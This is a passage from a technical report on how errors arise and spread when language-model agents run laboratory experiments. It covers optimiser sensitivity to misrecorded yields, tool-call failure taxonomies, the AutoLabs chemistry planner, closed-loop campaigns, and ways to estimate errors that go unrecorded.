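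Errors in the data spread more predictably. Suppose a Gaussian-process surrogate is fitted to one measurement, assumed to be noise-free, and the orchestrator records a yield of 70% as 90%. The prediction for another setting is then too high by 20 points times that setting's correlation with the measured one. The error is 18 points for a close neighbour with a correlation of 0.9, and 2 points for a distant setting with a correlation of 0.1. More measurements change these figures, but the effect of the wrong entry still tends to shrink with distance.

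An error in a recorded yield tends to last longer when the recorded value is too low than when it is too high. If the value is too high, the optimiser runs more experiments in that region, and their disappointing results are likely to expose the mistake. When the value is too low, the optimiser avoids the region and may never run the experiment that would correct the record. An orchestrator could guard against this by repeating a few of the experiments with surprisingly poor results, particularly where it would have predicted a good yield from its own knowledge.

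## What agent logs and working laboratories show

Researchers also study the traces of ordinary runs, without planted errors. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) combined 27 studies of agents published since 2023 and sorted more than sixty named kinds of failure into six groups, one of which covers tool calls. They call their work a narrative synthesis rather than a systematic review, and acknowledge that another team might group the failures differently.

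### Failures at each stage of a tool call

ToolScan, one of the studies in the synthesis, lists seven tool-call errors: making too few calls, repeating calls, calling a function that does not exist, misnaming an input, giving an input the wrong type, giving an input the wrong value, and formatting the call incorrectly.

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied only the inputs that models gave to tools. They found that models left inputs out, invented input names, added restrictions the user had not requested, broke the tool's format rules, or entered valid values that did not match the request. Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FAMA*, studied agents in simulated conversations such as customer service, and found that agents also picked the wrong item from a complicated reply or stopped too early.

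| Stage | Failures in the traces | Is there usually an error message? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | Calling the wrong tool, or one that does not exist | Only if the tool does not exist |
| Setting its inputs | Leaving out an input, inventing its name, or giving the wrong type or value | Often, but not for a plausible wrong value |
| Running it | A crash or other error during the call | Yes |
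| Reading its output | Picking the wrong item, or misunderstanding the reply | No |
| Deciding when to stop | Leaving part of the request undone, or repeating calls without progress | No |

One of Saeidi and colleagues' categories, breaking the organisation's rules, does not belong to a single stage. An agent can make every tool call correctly and still refund a ticket that the airline's policy excludes from refunds.

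Models seem to give tools plausible wrong values much more often than they invent input names. Xiong and colleagues started with 600 correct traces for each of four models, then changed the request, the tool's description or its replies in 15 ways. When they removed the first input value from the request, the models called the tool with a value that did not fit the task in 42% to 58% of runs. Invented input names, which a tool would reject, stayed below 4% under every change.

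Some of these failures are probably ordinary variation between runs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, the rate of unsuitable values was already 19% to 20% after a cosmetic change to the names in the tool's replies. All four models are also old. The result still fits another study in the synthesis, in which models tended to invent a missing value instead of asking the user for it.

Saeidi and colleagues used their error categories to choose remedies. A separate language-model agent examined each failed run for each kind of error, another picked the main cause, and a third selected helper agents to address it. With the small model Qwen3-4B, this raised the success rate on shopping tasks from 24.9% to 34.6%. With Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, it succeeded less often than a simpler method that alternates reasoning and tool calls (26.8% against 30.4%). The gains may be smaller on new tasks, because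 the team seems to have diagnosed the failures and tested the remedies on the same benchmarks.

### Agreement between raters

Researchers often measure how consistently people apply such categories with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance. If two raters give the same label to 90% of traces and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. Xiong and colleagues' three raters revised their categories until kappa exceeded 0.9, so people can apply these categories consistently after enough discussion. New raters would probably agree less, because the team kept revising until the score was high.

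Counts from different studies can't simply be added together, because the studies count different things. Suppose an agent leaves out a required input, gets an error, repeats the same call nine times and gives up. A study that counts faulty calls records ten errors, one that labels each run with every error it contains may record three, and one that counts only the main cause records one. In Xiong and colleagues' data, more than half of the failed runs contained more than one kind of failure. The benchmarks also differ in their tools and models, and Saeidi and colleagues found that even models tested on the same tasks had different main failures. The table can therefore help engineers decide what to look for, but they need traces from their own system to find out which failures are common there.

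### AutoLabs

In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) describe such failures in laboratory planning in detail. Their system, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, turns a written request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that measures and mixes chemicals in trays of vials.

In AutoLabs, a supervisor agent talks to the user and passes work to five other agents, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, assign chemicals to vials, plan steps such as heating and stirring, and write the final procedure. Another agent checks the procedure, and a mostly rule-based program converts it into a file for the robot. The lead author said in *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) that the team first used a single agent, which lost track of its instructions in long conversations.

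The calculating agent has four tools. Two find the volume of a chemical from its weight or its number of molecules, one finds the concentration of a percentage solution, and one works out how much of each of two chemicals a mixture needs. The tools get figures such as a chemical's density from a language model, so they too can give a wrong answer without reporting an error.

The team tested 20 versions of the system ten times each on five experiments and compared the results with an expert's procedures. They calculated an F1 score for the steps, where 1 is perfect, and the typical error in the amount of each chemical in each vial, as a fraction of the range of correct amounts.

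| Change to the system | Error in chemical amounts | F1 score for steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with a reasoning model instead of an ordinary one | Fell by 75% | Rose from 0.785 to 0.814 |
| Several agents, all with a reasoning model instead of only one | Fell from 0.09 to 0.03 | Fell from 0.86 to 0.80 |
| An added open-ended check for any mistake | Fell by 37% in one version and by over 50% in the others | Fell |
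| An added checklist of common mistakes | Less improvement than with the open-ended check | Rose with reasoning models |

The lower F1 scores came largely from extra steps that added water in several portions, which is inefficient but can still give the right mixture. The open-ended check always used a reasoning model, so in versions built on an ordinary model, some of the check's benefit may come from the stronger model rather than from the checking itself.

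The evidence for using several agents is mixed. A version with several agents had the smallest error in amounts, but a single agent with the same tools and checklist produced the best steps. The models were GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now several generations old, so the size of these effects may differ with newer models.

Calculation tools reduced the error in the two most complex experiments and increased it in one that used a 28% solution of ammonia. When the agent called the concentration tool, it entered the chemical's name as "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia". If the tool assumed 100% instead of 28%, all else equal, it would overstate the concentration by a factor of about 3.6, and the robot would add only 28% of the ammonia required. This is silent misuse, because "ammonia" is a valid name and the tool calculated correctly from it. Agents that used a reasoning model throughout rarely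 called the tools, so the comparison covers only the weaker versions.

### What human approval catches

AutoLabs asks users to clarify ambiguous details and choose hardware options such as pipette tip size, and a person must verify the procedure before the robot runs it. The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) therefore places the system below the third level on its autonomy scale. Having a person monitor the robot, ready to stop it in an emergency, would not necessarily lower the level.

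Human review improved the procedures but did not remove every error. One expert engineer, working with the system to get the best result, improved both measures on most experiments. The engineer still did not notice that stirring commands were missing in one experiment, or that caps and stirring speeds were assigned to the wrong trays in another. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that such details are easy to miss when a person is concentrating on the chemicals.

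Three data scientists and software engineers also answered the system's questions but did not correct its mistakes. On the simpler experiments, the procedures from their runs were less accurate than when the reply to every question told the system to use its best judgement. A person who cannot judge the answer may therefore add errors instead of removing them.

Clearer requests also helped. The system almost always included the step of cooling the samples to 25°C when the request mentioned it, but left it out about half the time otherwise.

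The robot physically carried out only the two simplest of the five experiments. The other three ran in a simulation, which can check whether the robot can follow the instructions but not whether the chemistry is right. Two successes in two attempts are also weak evidence of reliability, since a system that worked only half the time would achieve them one time in four.

### Language models in charge of real experiments

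AutoLabs plans an experiment once, whereas the agent in Möller and colleagues' two campaigns directed an optimiser that learned from each result. Two other physical studies provide context for those campaigns, though in both the language model chose experiments without an optimiser. One is Qin and colleagues' dye-mixing test. *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, by Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, describes the other, a search for a catalyst with 25 adjustable settings. Möller and colleagues summarise that paper.

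| Study | Experiments | Human involvement | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dye mixing | 288 in six campaigns, half of them directed by a conventional optimiser | None during the campaigns | None that needed a person |
| Droplet angle | 27, plus one final experiment | 11 turns of conversation in under three hours | 1 impossible mixture, 2 missing measurements |
| Reaction yield | 26, of which 23 were valid | 69 turns of conversation in just over five days | 3 failed analyses |
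| Catalyst search | 160 | People inspected the model's reasoning | Silent errors in reasoning |

The operator took 69 turns of conversation during the yield campaign, or three for every valid experiment. Not every turn was a rescue, since a turn can also be a question, an approval or a new goal. A technician also had to confirm the layout of the vials before the chemistry could begin. Work on the hardware stopped the campaign for nearly two days, while the robot was busy for only 34 hours. The dye-mixing robot ran for more than 24 hours without help, but it repeated one simple operation with four liquids.

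Some results need interpretation. For the first reaction in the yield campaign, the robot reported a yield of exactly zero and marked the analysis as successful. Either the reaction had made no product or the software had missed it. When the operator prompted it, the agent retrieved the raw measurement and confirmed that the instrument had completed all 32 scans. It found only background noise where the product's signal should have been, so the zero was probably real. The agent also set up a program to stop the campaign after five such results in a row, because a long run of zeros would suggest a broken instrument.

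In the catalyst search, the language model concentrated on a narrow group of mixtures and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. Expert chemists, also limited to 160 experiments, tried more varied mixtures and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two separate runs of the model. The model was faster. It spent about one hour reasoning, compared with 34.7 person-hours for the chemists, and ran twice as many experiments in a given time. Two runs and one team of chemists are too few to settle which is better. The study is still useful because it included a human comparison and had people read the model's reasoning, a step most automated campaigns try to avoid.

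### A missing measurement recorded as a bad result

The droplet campaign is the clearest physical example of failed experiments misleading an optimiser. The agent was looking for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent with a contact angle of 65°. Its script recorded every failed experiment as 180°, the worst possible value.

The first mixture to fail required 60% ethanol, but the equipment could reach only about 50%. After the script recorded 180° for it, the optimiser's next eight proposals all had less than 20% ethanol. With the operator's approval, the agent lowered the ethanol limit to 50% and moved the 13 valid results into a new campaign.

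Two mixtures with 30% to 36% ethanol then gave no measurement. They were close to the best mixtures found so far, but the script recorded 180° for both, which steered the optimiser away from that region. The experimentalist traced the missing measurements to a light that had moved slightly, which prevented the software from finding the edge of the droplet. Nobody told the agent this during the campaign.

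The measuring system had returned no value, which made the failure obvious, but the script turned the missing value into false data that looked like any other result. The software in Cissé and colleagues' simulated campaigns similarly hid failures by replacing unreadable proposals with random experiments.

The agent recognised the problem when it reviewed the results and proposed a third campaign that kept only the 18 valid ones. The new script repeated a failed measurement up to twice and left it out of the optimiser's data if it still failed. The next five experiments had no failures, and the best angle improved to 68.1°. An agent can therefore find and repair such a mistake, but this one was in its own system's script, and the false values had already influenced the search. The agent might have found the problem sooner if it could have seen the camera images.

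*Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) describes a safer approach to failed analyses. An ordinary program analysed 203 light measurements of thin films and failed on 20. A language-model agent could change the program's settings within fixed limits and try again, or report that there was no reliable value. It recovered 16 values and left four blank. However, it kept all 183 values the program had already returned, so these counts do not show whether it would have noticed a wrong one.

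### Success rates in everyday work

Records of a company's daily work can cover far more tasks than a laboratory campaign, but success rates calculated from them are easy to misread. Suppose a company's agents complete half of the research tasks staff give them, but 80% of those that involve monitoring training runs and 20% of those that involve writing code.

The difference between monitoring and writing code matters more to someone delegating a task than the average of the two. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and describing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. Suppose also that a failed attempt is useless and the researcher always recognises it. Delegation then saves an average of 1 hour 54 minutes on monitoring and 6 minutes on writing code. If describing and checking takes a full hour, delegating code-writing loses an average of 24 minutes.

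Monitoring a training run is close to what an orchestrator does when it uses reinforcement learning as a tool, but a success rate for monitoring is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs had problems. If three runs in four have no problem, an agent that always reports no problem will be right 75% of the time and miss every fault.

A rising average can also reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate, unlike on PostTrainBench, where every agent gets the same tasks. If monitoring grows from half of the delegated tasks to 70%, the average in this example rises from 50% to 62%, even though the agents are no better. Researchers may also give better agents harder work, which can lower the average even though the agents have improved.

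Success rates also don't measure how useful the incomplete attempts were, how long people spent checking, or whether the failures were obvious. An agent that reports after ten minutes that it can't do a task wastes little time, but faulty code that passes a quick inspection can create more work than the original task.

### Errors missing from the record

Field reports tend to come from people with a working system to present. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-driving laboratories notes that much of the literature demonstrates a particular platform, which makes direct comparison difficult. OpenAI says that its case studies of scientists using GPT-5 are curated illustrations rather than a systematic sample, and don't cover every way the model fails. Such reports are good evidence that something is possible, but they can't show how often it works, because nobody knows how many failed attempts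 went unpublished.

Many reports also have no comparison group. Möller and colleagues had a human-directed comparison for their reaction campaign but not for their droplet campaign. An optimiser with a correctly written script might have reached 68.1° in fewer experiments without the agent, or a person might have noticed the moved light sooner. Running the same search several times with and without the agent would help test these possibilities, though each repetition takes laboratory time.

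The record also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. The fault-injection experiments suggest agents miss many silent errors, and the AutoLabs engineer also missed some mistakes. A laboratory can estimate the number of undetected errors by having two people review the same traces separately. If the first reviewer finds 10 errors and the second finds 8, including 4 of the first reviewer's 10, the second found 40% of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the errors, there are about 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so about six remain. The estimate assumes the reviewers miss errors independently. If both tend to overlook the same details, such as stirring speeds, the true number is higher.
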